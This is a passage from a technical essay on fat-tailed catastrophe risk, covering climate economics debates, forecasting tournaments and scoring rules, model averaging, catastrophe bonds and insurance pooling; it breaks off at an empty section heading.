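Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the second premise with an example. Suppose a killer asteroid might strike the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay this even if the chance of a strike is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Societies do not behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should.

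Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejects infinite marginal utility and shows what happens without it. He compares two forecasts of warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. One is exponential and the other a power law with a tail index of 4/3. They give chances of 0.7% and 4.1% for more than 10°C. Consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of today's level after T degrees of warming, and η is 2. Pindyck then assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some level of warming. His formulas give these averages, in units of today's value:

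| Value stops rising at | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

If the value stops rising at 5°C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, because moderate warming is more likely under the exponential. The chance of more than 2°C is 36% under the exponential and 23% under the power law. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin gives little guidance for policy by itself.

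The table also supports Weitzman's reply, which he makes in the original paper and again in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Any cap makes the average finite, but under the power law the average then depends on where the cap is. Raising the cap from 5 to 100°C increases the average eightfold under the power law and by only a quarter under the exponential.

Other critics would put an upper limit on the warming instead. Costello, Neubert and co-authors proved that a finite upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity, and Nordhaus proposes one for climate sensitivity. He compares carbon dioxide with temperature over 400,000 years, using an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica. A simple regression gives about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. This should be too high, because past warming also released carbon dioxide, and the regression counts some of that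 warming as an effect of the gas. Nordhaus suggests cutting the distribution off at around 12°C.

Weitzman answers that a limit on warming does not settle how bad the warming would be. At 10°C, consumption falls by 19% in Nordhaus's economic model and by 91% under Pindyck's formula. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 1.5 times as much as it is today in the first case and 121 times as much in the second. Nobody has data on economies at such temperatures, so this gap seems harder to close than the one in climate sensitivity.

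Nordhaus also doubts the first premise, and tests it against economic history. He takes falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and fits a power law to the ratio of output before a disaster to output after it. The tail index is 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for those with falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus concludes that with an index of 3, the infinity would arise only if η were at least 4, which is higher than people's usual aversion to risk.

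This appears to confuse the tail index with the exponent of a density. The answer becomes infinite once η reaches the tail index, so with an index of 3, η needs to be only 3. For the deepest disasters the threshold is about 2.4, well inside the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck takes from the economic literature for η. The usual value of 2 still gives a finite answer, but the margin is much smaller. The index of 2.4 is also uncertain, with a standard error of at least 0.75.

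In Weitzman's version, the average is infinite for every positive η, not just high values, because he assumes that the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail. The ratio of present to future consumption then has a tail fatter than any power law. His assumption is much stronger than any that Nordhaus's disasters can confirm.

Another objection is that people can learn as they go. If warming turns out to be severe, they can cut emissions faster or remove carbon from the air, so they need not spend money now to guard against the whole tail. Weitzman doubts that they would learn in time. By his figures, about 70% of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, and in 2009 he knew of no way to remove it quickly on a large scale. This is a good reply for climate change, but it would not apply to a hazard that people can reverse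 quickly.

Nordhaus adds that an infinite expected loss does not determine which policy to choose, because the theorem does not include policies. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice among policies, however much damage they would do.

The dispute becomes clearer with a finite floor. Let λ be the price of safety: to avoid a very small chance q of ending civilisation, people would give up a share of about λq of their consumption. Weitzman's formulas with η = 2 then give the largest share worth paying to remove a risk of any size q:

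w = λq / (1 + λq)

For a risk of one in 200, w is 33% if λ = 100, roughly the usual value of a single life in years of consumption. It is 83% if λ = 1,000, which Weitzman offers as a possible value for civilisation. Nordhaus's asteroid, with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰, would justify paying only one ten-millionth of consumption even at λ = 1,000. So a bound eliminates absurd payments for tiny risks, but the payment for a moderate risk still depends heavily on λ.

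This calculation takes q as given, so it involves no fat tail. The tail matters for estimating q, but much of the sensitivity that Weitzman points to comes from the value of avoiding a catastrophe. He is right that an untestable assumption can greatly change a cost-benefit analysis. The infinity adds little, because it depends on placing unlimited value on the last fraction of a percent of consumption.

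A tail can also matter when the expected loss is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. Nordhaus calls a case like this "weak tail dominance", meaning that the tail strongly affects the answer, but the answer converges as one includes ever rarer events.

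### When the argument itself is flawed

The methods above average over parameters, but a whole risk assessment can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound and ¬A the event that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

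Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation more precise or lowering its result to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

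The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built on that theory or in the calculations. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.3%.

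The same reasoning applies to the choice of tail. In the earlier example of a $10 billion regional loss, the Gaussian-like tail gave a probability of 10⁻³⁴ and the power law gave 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure of the Gaussian-like tail and gives the power law the other 0.1% should forecast 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 21 million. To justify a forecast near 10⁻³⁴, the forecaster would have to give the power law a probability of no more than about 10⁻³⁰.

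According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing fears about particle experiments. Such a number can describe what a theory implies, but it cannot be anyone's full uncertainty about the outcome.

One might object that errors could just as well make the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when P(X|A) is extremely low, almost any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher. A more serious difficulty is that P(X|¬A) may itself be tiny. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and a rounding error in a report on colliders does not make colliders dangerous. In the example, the flaw term exceeds the report's own figure only if P(X|¬A) is above one in a million:

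| P(X\|¬A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Most of the flaws counted in the error rates above would leave a conclusion about safety intact, so the rates alone are not enough to estimate the risk. A broader definition of a flaw raises P(¬A) but lowers P(X|¬A). The relevant quantity is their product, the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens.

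P(X|¬A) is roughly the probability one would give without the argument. For some risks, other evidence keeps this low. Suppose astronomers calculate a 10⁻¹² yearly chance of a large asteroid impact from the orbits they have tracked. If the calculation is wrong, they can still use the general rate of such impacts, which Ord and colleagues put at about one in a billion per year. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the total is about 2 × 10⁻¹², twice the calculated figure. For a new technology with no such record, P(X|¬A) is largely a matter of judgement, and the flaw term can be anywhere from negligible to dominant.

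A second, independent argument for safety reduces the flaw term without requiring a better estimate of P(X|¬A). If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With P(X|¬A) still at one in a thousand, the flaw term falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. But this works only if the arguments fail for unrelated reasons. For example, two calculations that assume a thin tail will both be wrong if the tail is fat.

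## Forecasting whether, and forecasting how large

Many forecasts of catastrophe answer a yes/no question, such as whether a war will kill more than a million people by 2030. The forecast is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1 whether the tail of war deaths is thin or fat. The number of deaths has a much wider range, so a forecaster can get the probability right and still be far wrong about how much harm to expect.

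### The expected size above a threshold

Let K be the threshold in the question. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from events larger than K into two parts:

expected loss above K = K·P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The expected loss from events larger than K has two parts. The first is K times the probability that an event exceeds K. The second is the expected loss above K, which a yes/no forecast leaves out. Under a power law with α above 1, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first part, which is 1.5 times at α = 3 and about 7.7 times at α = 1.15.

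Taleb proved in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2020 that as a threshold K grows, the average size of events above K, divided by K, tends to 1 for a thin tail and to α/(α − 1) for a fat one. For example, events above K exceed it by an average of 1/λ under an exponential distribution, which becomes negligible compared with K, whereas under a power law the average excess grows in proportion to K.

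| Chance of exceeding K | Gaussian | Lognormal, σ = 3 | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.37 | 18 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.15 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

The lognormal's ratio also tends to 1, but too slowly for the limit to be much use in practice. At the one-in-10,000 level, it is still twice the ratio for a power law with α = 3.

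Suppose a region has a 2% chance each year of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people, and the tail index is 1.15. The median such disaster kills about 1,830 people. Treating this toll as typical and multiplying it by 2% gives 37 expected deaths a year. The correct figure is 153, because the mean toll is so far above the median that about 90% of these disasters kill fewer people than the mean. Taleb concludes that under fat tails there is no typical disaster, and that words like "collapse" do not define an event well enough to insure against it.

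The probability of a large loss and the expected loss from such events can even move in opposite directions. If a lognormal loss has a fixed mean m, the chance of a loss above m is 40% at σ = 0.5, 16% at σ = 2 and 2.3% at σ = 4. The expected loss from events above m rises from 0.60m to 0.84m and 0.98m at the same values of σ. A forecaster who correctly lowered the probability from 40% to 2.3% could give the impression that the danger had fallen.

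Taleb's simplest example is a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price move in standard deviations. It forecasts that moves will average less than 1. If the moves over a week are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the forecast is correct and the fund gains 2. If they are six zeros and a 5, the average is the same, so the forecast is again correct, but the fund loses 18.

### Overestimating small probabilities

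Psychologists have often found that people overestimate the frequency of rare dangers such as floods, tornadoes and botulism. Taleb thinks that many of these people are responding to the expected harm, while the experimenters compare their answers with the probability alone. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, the expected loss above K is 11 times K·P(X > K). Someone who treats a 1% chance of exceeding K as an 11% chance of losing exactly K therefore gets the expected loss right. The corrected figure isn't a true probability, since a 10% chance would become 110%. Under a Gaussian, the same correction would raise 1% only to about 1.15%.

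This shows that an overestimate can lead to sensible decisions, but not that people overestimate for this reason. Taleb accepts that people also give too much weight to small probabilities in experiments with a fixed prize, where the size of the outcome is known and there is nothing to correct for. Whatever causes that error may also make people overestimate the probability of floods. A better test would be whether people overestimate the probability of fat-tailed hazards more than that of equally likely thin-tailed ones.

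The correction is also risky if it isn't disclosed, because an engineer who receives the 11% figure and multiplies it by the average size of a disaster will count the tail twice. It seems better to report the probability and the size separately.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

In June 2020 two critics of pandemic forecasting, Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, published opposing essays on whether it had failed. The International Institute of Forecasters arranged for the essays to appear at the same time and then invited longer papers, as it explains in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

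Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, list forecasts that were far too high. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. For an earlier swine flu epidemic, forecasts of deaths in the United Kingdom ranged from 3,100 to 65,000, and the toll was 457. The three blame poor data, models in which everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and exponential growth, which magnifies small errors. They want forecasters to publish full probability distributions, keep checking their models against results, and examine the worst cases for lockdowns as well as for the virus.

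In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) object to making single point forecasts of such variables at all. In one of their examples, a lognormal with a high variance, 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean, so a perfect forecast of the mean will usually look too high. When the tail exponent α is 1 or less, the variable has no finite mean, and they suggest treating anything with α below 2.5 as unforecastable in practice.

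Fat tails also explain why epidemics are so hard to forecast. An outbreak that grows at rate r for time t multiplies by e^(rt). If 1,000 cases grow at 10% a day for 60 days, they become about 400,000, and at 12% a day they become 1.3 million. Exponential growth turns a thin tail into a fat one, as it does for the fire that spreads until rain stops it, but here the uncertain quantity is the growth rate. If r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the number of cases has a tail index of λ/t. Doubling the forecast horizon therefore halves the tail index, as long as growth stays exponential.

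The two sides disagree less about point forecasts than their papers' titles suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers never summarise a skewed distribution by a single number. They also deny that Ioannidis advised waiting for better evidence before acting, and say that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths seemed possible.

The two groups disagree more deeply about what happens as data come in. Ioannidis and colleagues accept extreme value methods early in an epidemic but would drop the extreme forecasts once researchers have measured how the disease spreads and whom it kills. Taleb and colleagues answer that new knowledge may change the scale of a pandemic but leaves its tail the same. For a particular disease, Ioannidis and colleagues seem to have the better argument. If a virus kills 1% of the people it infects and does not change, it cannot directly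 kill more than about 80 million people, however fat the tail of past epidemics is. This limit does not apply to the next virus or to a deadlier variant of the same one, which are the cases that worry Taleb and colleagues most.

The tail estimates come from a historical record of 72 epidemics, which Ioannidis and colleagues call a biased selection of famous outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory is supposed to select extremes, and that missing outbreaks with a few deaths do not matter. This answers only part of the objection, because Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that thousands of missing outbreaks may have passed the list's own threshold of 1,000 deaths.

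Publishing a distribution does not solve the problem if the distribution is too narrow. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. It reports that the teams' 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time during the growth phases of three large waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* finds that around two-thirds of the models it evaluated did worse than assuming cases would stay the same.

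Forecasts are also hard to score when they prompt people to prevent what they predict. Taleb and colleagues would treat such a forecast as a warning and not score it. That is reasonable for a warning that states what will happen if nobody acts, but it also makes the warning very hard to refute.

### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence services' research agency and called the most accurate participants "superforecasters". He and Taleb once agreed about the limits of such contests. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes/no bets from outcomes that can vary in size and states that yes/no bets represent most real exposures poorly.

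In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb grants that people can become good at yes/no forecasts when they get quick feedback. He worries that this success makes them overlook the size of the events they forecast. He notes that a few observers before 1914 foresaw a war between the great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people.

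The agreement ended when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" in their COVID-19 paper and objected to using tournaments to estimate tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgements about events in the near future, not to estimate tails. The organisers deliberately chose questions about events that seemed 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

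Their main argument is that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. A government cannot prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so it must decide which are too unlikely to bother with. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

Tetlock and colleagues also admit that their methods may help less as events get rarer. They roughly estimate that, with an alarm threshold that catches half of all events, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of cases where no event follows, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. If these rates also held for events with a 0.1% chance, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for every event they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 620. Superforecasters would still do better, but a government could hardly act on either group's alarms.

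In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches complement each other. They argue that being good at predicting P(X > K) provides no information about the expected loss above K. This goes too far, because if the shape of the tail is known, the expected loss is proportional to the probability. But the shape is often the larger source of uncertainty. With a 2% chance of exceeding K, the expected loss above K is 0.03K if α = 3 and 0.22K if α = 1.1. Correcting a probability from 1% to 2% would remove a twofold error, but the expected loss would still differ about sevenfold between these two values of α.

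Their reply adds a result about converting probabilities into sizes. Under a power law, the size that has probability P of being exceeded is L·P^(−1/α), where L sets the scale. If P is uncertain and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this size has an infinite mean whenever α is 1 or less, because values of P near zero correspond to enormous events. The result matters to an engineer who asks how high the 1,000-year flood will be, but it matters less to a forecaster who is given a fixed threshold K and only has to estimate P.

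Taleb and colleagues also ask whether anyone would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Probably few people would, but that change raises the expected loss by only 13%. In Tetlock's pandemic example, the expected loss rises tenfold if the severity stays the same.

### How little a score rewards accuracy on rare events

Tournaments usually rank forecasters by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

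p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term on the right, so the expected penalty for a wrong forecast is (f − p)². If the true chance is 0.1% and a forecaster gives 0.01%, the penalty is 0.0009², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The same tenfold understatement brings a penalty of about 0.2 when the true chance is 50%, which is 250,000 times as much. A forecaster who wants to win therefore has far more to gain from working on the 50% question than on the 0.1% one.

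The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected cost of the wrong forecast is then

p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

which comes to 0.0014 in the rare case. The two scores use different units, so it is more useful to compare how well they rank forecasters. Suppose that one forecaster gives the correct 0.1% on every question, a second always gives 0.01%, and the questions are independent. The chance that the first ends up with the better total is:

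| Resolved questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 88% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 99% |

With 100 questions, most likely none of the events happens, and the forecaster who gave the lower probability wins under either score. Ranking the two forecasters correctly 95% of the time takes about 5,000 questions with the logarithmic score and about 11,000 with the Brier score, far more than any tournament on catastrophes has.

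The logarithmic score is better here because it penalizes the second forecaster much more when an event happens. For the same reason, one unexpected event can decide a contest, and a forecaster who gave an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. Tetlock and colleagues still recommend the logarithmic score for tail risks.

Chance affects forecasters' rankings even on ordinary questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) considers a contest with 100 questions whose true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who knew all of these probabilities would have an expected total Brier score of 16.75. One who was wrong by ten percentage points on every question would score only 1 point worse on average, and would beat the perfect forecaster about 11% of the time. With hundreds of such entrants, the winner is unlikely to be the best forecaster.

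Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose "reciprocal scoring", which gives forecasters feedback in days instead of decades. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. However, the teams may share a mistake. If both wrongly assume a thin tail, they will predict each other very well and still be wrong about the catastrophe, so the method is better at reducing careless answers than at determining whether the tail is fat or thin.

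### Tournaments on catastrophic risk

The largest attempt to forecast global catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the period up to 2100, and earned rewards for persuading each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

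By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still did not beat the trend rule.

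Assuming no change did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. That rule works very well on such questions until one of the events occurs, so its success is weak evidence that the risks are low.

The participants' largest errors were about technology. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Both groups expected clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from air to advance faster than they did. The AI results favour the specialists, but the four questions are closely related, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

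The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. This is not surprising with 38 questions, few of them about disasters. Even a correlation would not have proved much, because skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to forecasting the chance of a nuclear war.

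In a follow-up on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with opposing views to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore 99.88% by the sceptics' figure and 80% by the concerned group's, so reaching 2100 without one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. Looking for earlier signs is sensible for this reason, but its value depends on whether those signs are linked to the catastrophe.

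### Ladders of thresholds

The tournament also asked about two sizes of disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. The median specialist gave 20% and 6%. Extinction means roughly ten times as many deaths, so between these two points the superforecasters' answers fall like a power law with α of about 0.95 and the specialists' like one with α of about 0.52. The groups therefore disagreed about the tail as well as about the overall risk. Neither question alone would have revealed this. (The figures are rough, because extinction and lesser catastrophes may have different causes.)

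A longer ladder of thresholds gives more information. Suppose that a forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths at 10%, more than 10,000 at 2%, more than 100,000 at 0.4% and more than a million at 0.08%. Each step divides the chance by five, so α is about 0.70. If the same power law holds between the thresholds and continues up to a ceiling of 8 billion, the formula for the expected loss gives:

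| Part of the death toll | Chance of reaching it | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10% | 330 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2% | 660 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.4% | 1,330 |
| 1 million to 8 billion | 0.08% | 37,100 |

Using the first threshold alone would have given an estimate of 100 deaths a year. All four thresholds account for about 2,400, and the part above the highest one adds 15 times as much. A ladder should therefore extend close to the ceiling, even though forecasters will find the top steps hard to judge. If it stops earlier, the organisers have to state what they assume beyond it. If they assumed that no disaster could kill more than 10 million people, for instance, the last row would fall from 37,100 to about 2,700.

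Ladders make inconsistent answers easier to spot. A forecaster who gives 1% for a million deaths and 0.9% for ten million implies an α below 0.05, and may want to reconsider. The lower steps also resolve more often, so organisers can check them within a few years. The results apply to the upper steps only if the same tail continues upward.

With enough thresholds, a ladder becomes a full distribution. Organisers can score it by adding up the Brier scores at all thresholds, which gives the continuous ranked probability score. If the thresholds are evenly spaced by number of deaths, the range from one million to ten million counts 1,000 times as much as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two ranges count equally, and the score depends less on a single huge event.

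Decisions often require the expected loss above a threshold. It is more practical to ask forecasters for the distribution of losses, score that, and calculate the expected loss from it, stating the assumed ceiling, than to ask for the expected loss directly. The usual score for a direct forecast, the squared error, has an infinite expected value when α is 2 or less, and in practice the largest disaster in the record would determine which forecaster scored best.

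## Deciding when the tail cannot be settled

Many decisions have to be made before there is enough data to identify the tail. An insurer has to set a premium this year, even if several models of the tail fit its records about equally well. It can average the models, use the most cautious one, limit its potential loss, or refuse the risk.

### Averaging rival models

The $10 billion regional loss had a yearly probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ under a power law and 10⁻¹⁰ under an exponential fitted to the same two points. A forecaster who gives the exponential a weight of 90% and the power law 10% gets

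0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

or once in about 210,000 years. This is some 48,000 times the exponential estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the model that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. The power law supplies 10% of the average at $2 billion, 53% at $4 billion and 99.998% at $10 billion.

The choice of candidates matters more than their exact weights. Far enough out, any average of this kind is roughly the fattest tail multiplied by its weight, because the other tails are negligible by comparison. Cutting the power law's weight from 10% to 1% lowers the estimate tenfold, but leaving the power law out lowers it 48,000-fold.

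The method of averaging matters too. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, with the same weights, gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 13,000 times lower than the ordinary average. If the weights are the chances that each model is right, the ordinary average is correct, since it gives the expected number of losses.

Clauset and Woodard decided against averaging their three models of the tail for terrorist attacks. They warn that an average can hide uncertainty about the tail's structure and produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, and they knew of no averaging method that suited their approach. With equal weights, their estimates of 30%, 19% and 11% would have averaged 20%, which is within a factor of two of each. In the regional example, the average is far from both estimates, and a reader who saw only the average could not tell that it depends on a 10% weight.

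Averaging over tails can also leave out larger uncertainties. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts depended more on the number of attacks than on the tail. It estimates the attack rate and the tail together, so the final range reflects the uncertainty in both.

### Choosing the cautious model

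Some forecasters pick the fattest plausible tail to be safe. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026) does this for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a disaster causes large enough losses. About $65.5 billion of these bonds and similar securities were outstanding in mid-2026.

Medina and Wei fitted three distributions to the total cost of severe storms in the United States in each year from 1980 to 2024. The worst year, 2023, cost $55.7 billion. The candidates were a Weibull (here a stretched exponential), a lognormal and a Lomax, which has a power-law tail:

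P(X > x) = (1 + x/28.92)^(−3.44), with x in billions of dollars

The Weibull, Lomax and lognormal fitted about equally well, with weights of 55%, 24% and 21% under a standard method for weighting models by their fit. Medina and Wei chose the Lomax as "a more conservative choice" that also makes the calculations easier and has the always-decreasing density their theory needs.

The fitted parameters give the probabilities below. For the Weibull, they assume a shape of 0.80, which reproduces the published fit.

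| Loss in a year above | Weibull | Lomax | Lognormal | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 18% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 160 |
| $200 billion | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 870 |

The lognormal gives higher probabilities than the Lomax for losses from $20 billion to about $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. The Lomax is the only fat tail of the three, so it must eventually give the highest probabilities, but it overtakes the lognormal only at that point. The lognormal also supplies 82% of the weighted average at $200 billion, despite having the smallest weight. A cautious forecaster should compare the models at the size of loss that matters rather than assume that the fat-tailed one gives the highest probability there.

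All three fits also treat losses in 1980 and 2024 as draws from the same distribution. Losses exceeded $40 billion in three of the last five years. The Lomax fit gives each year only a 5% chance of this, so three or more such years out of five would have a probability of about 1 in 800. For losses of this size, the upward trend probably matters more than the choice of tail.

### Limiting the exposure

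An insurer can avoid some of the problem by promising less. Many contracts cover only losses between an attachment point and a limit. In one of Medina and Wei's designs, the bond pays for yearly storm losses between $20.0 billion and $43.7 billion. The expected payout is $2.1 billion a year under the Weibull, $2.0 billion under the Lomax and $2.5 billion under the lognormal. For unlimited cover above $43.7 billion, the expected payouts would be $0.7 billion, $1.3 billion and $3.4 billion, respectively. The estimates differ by about 20% below the limit and fivefold above it. The limit protects only the investors from that larger uncertainty, because the insurer still bears the losses above it.

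Insurers also rely on pooling many independent risks, and this works badly when tails are very fat. Suppose that n members share their losses equally. For a very high level t, the average loss exceeds t mostly because a single loss exceeds nt. The chance of that is about

n · P(X > nt) = n^(1 − α) · P(X > t)

so pooling multiplies each member's chance of a loss above t by n^(1 − α):

| Tail index α | 10 members | 100 members |
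|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With a hundred members, the chance falls by only about a third at α = 1.1. At α = 0.7, it becomes four times as large, because each member now shares in every other member's catastrophes.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that for independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, pooling raises the chance of exceeding any given level above the minimum loss. If α = 1 and the smallest loss is 1, a single loss has a 10% chance of exceeding 10, while the average of two has an 11.5% chance. In the paper's market model, people with such losses do not share them with each other, though they may gain by passing them to outsiders who tolerate risk better.

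Published tail indices often fall in this range. Chen and colleagues list estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some wind losses, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) finds the same reversal in models with infinite means but acknowledges that they may not be relevant in practice.

Real losses do have a ceiling, which makes their mean finite. Chen and colleagues prove that a high ceiling does not rescue pooling for someone who cares about the chance of passing a particular level. With ten equal shares and a ceiling c on each loss, pooling still raises the chance of exceeding any level up to c/10. (Someone who weighs all outcomes by a standard risk-averse utility function would prefer to pool once the mean is finite.)

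A pool can set a much lower ceiling. Suppose that ten independent regions each have a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. Each region pays the first $1 billion of its loss, and the pool pays up to $4 billion of the rest. The probability that two or more regions claim in the same year is only 0.4%, so a reserve of $4 billion, or $400 million per region, is enough in at least 99.6% of years. This holds whatever the tail looks like above $1 billion. The tail determines how often a region's loss exceeds its cover. If α = 0.7, about a third of the losses that lead to claims exceed $5 billion, and if α = 3, fewer than 1% do.

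Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang (2025) write in *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* that a real pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, uses layers of this kind. They conclude that, for extremely rare losses, suitable layers leave each member with only the loss it agreed to keep. That conclusion seems too strong for a small pool, since each of the ten regions above still has to contribute $400 million.

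### Precaution against ruin

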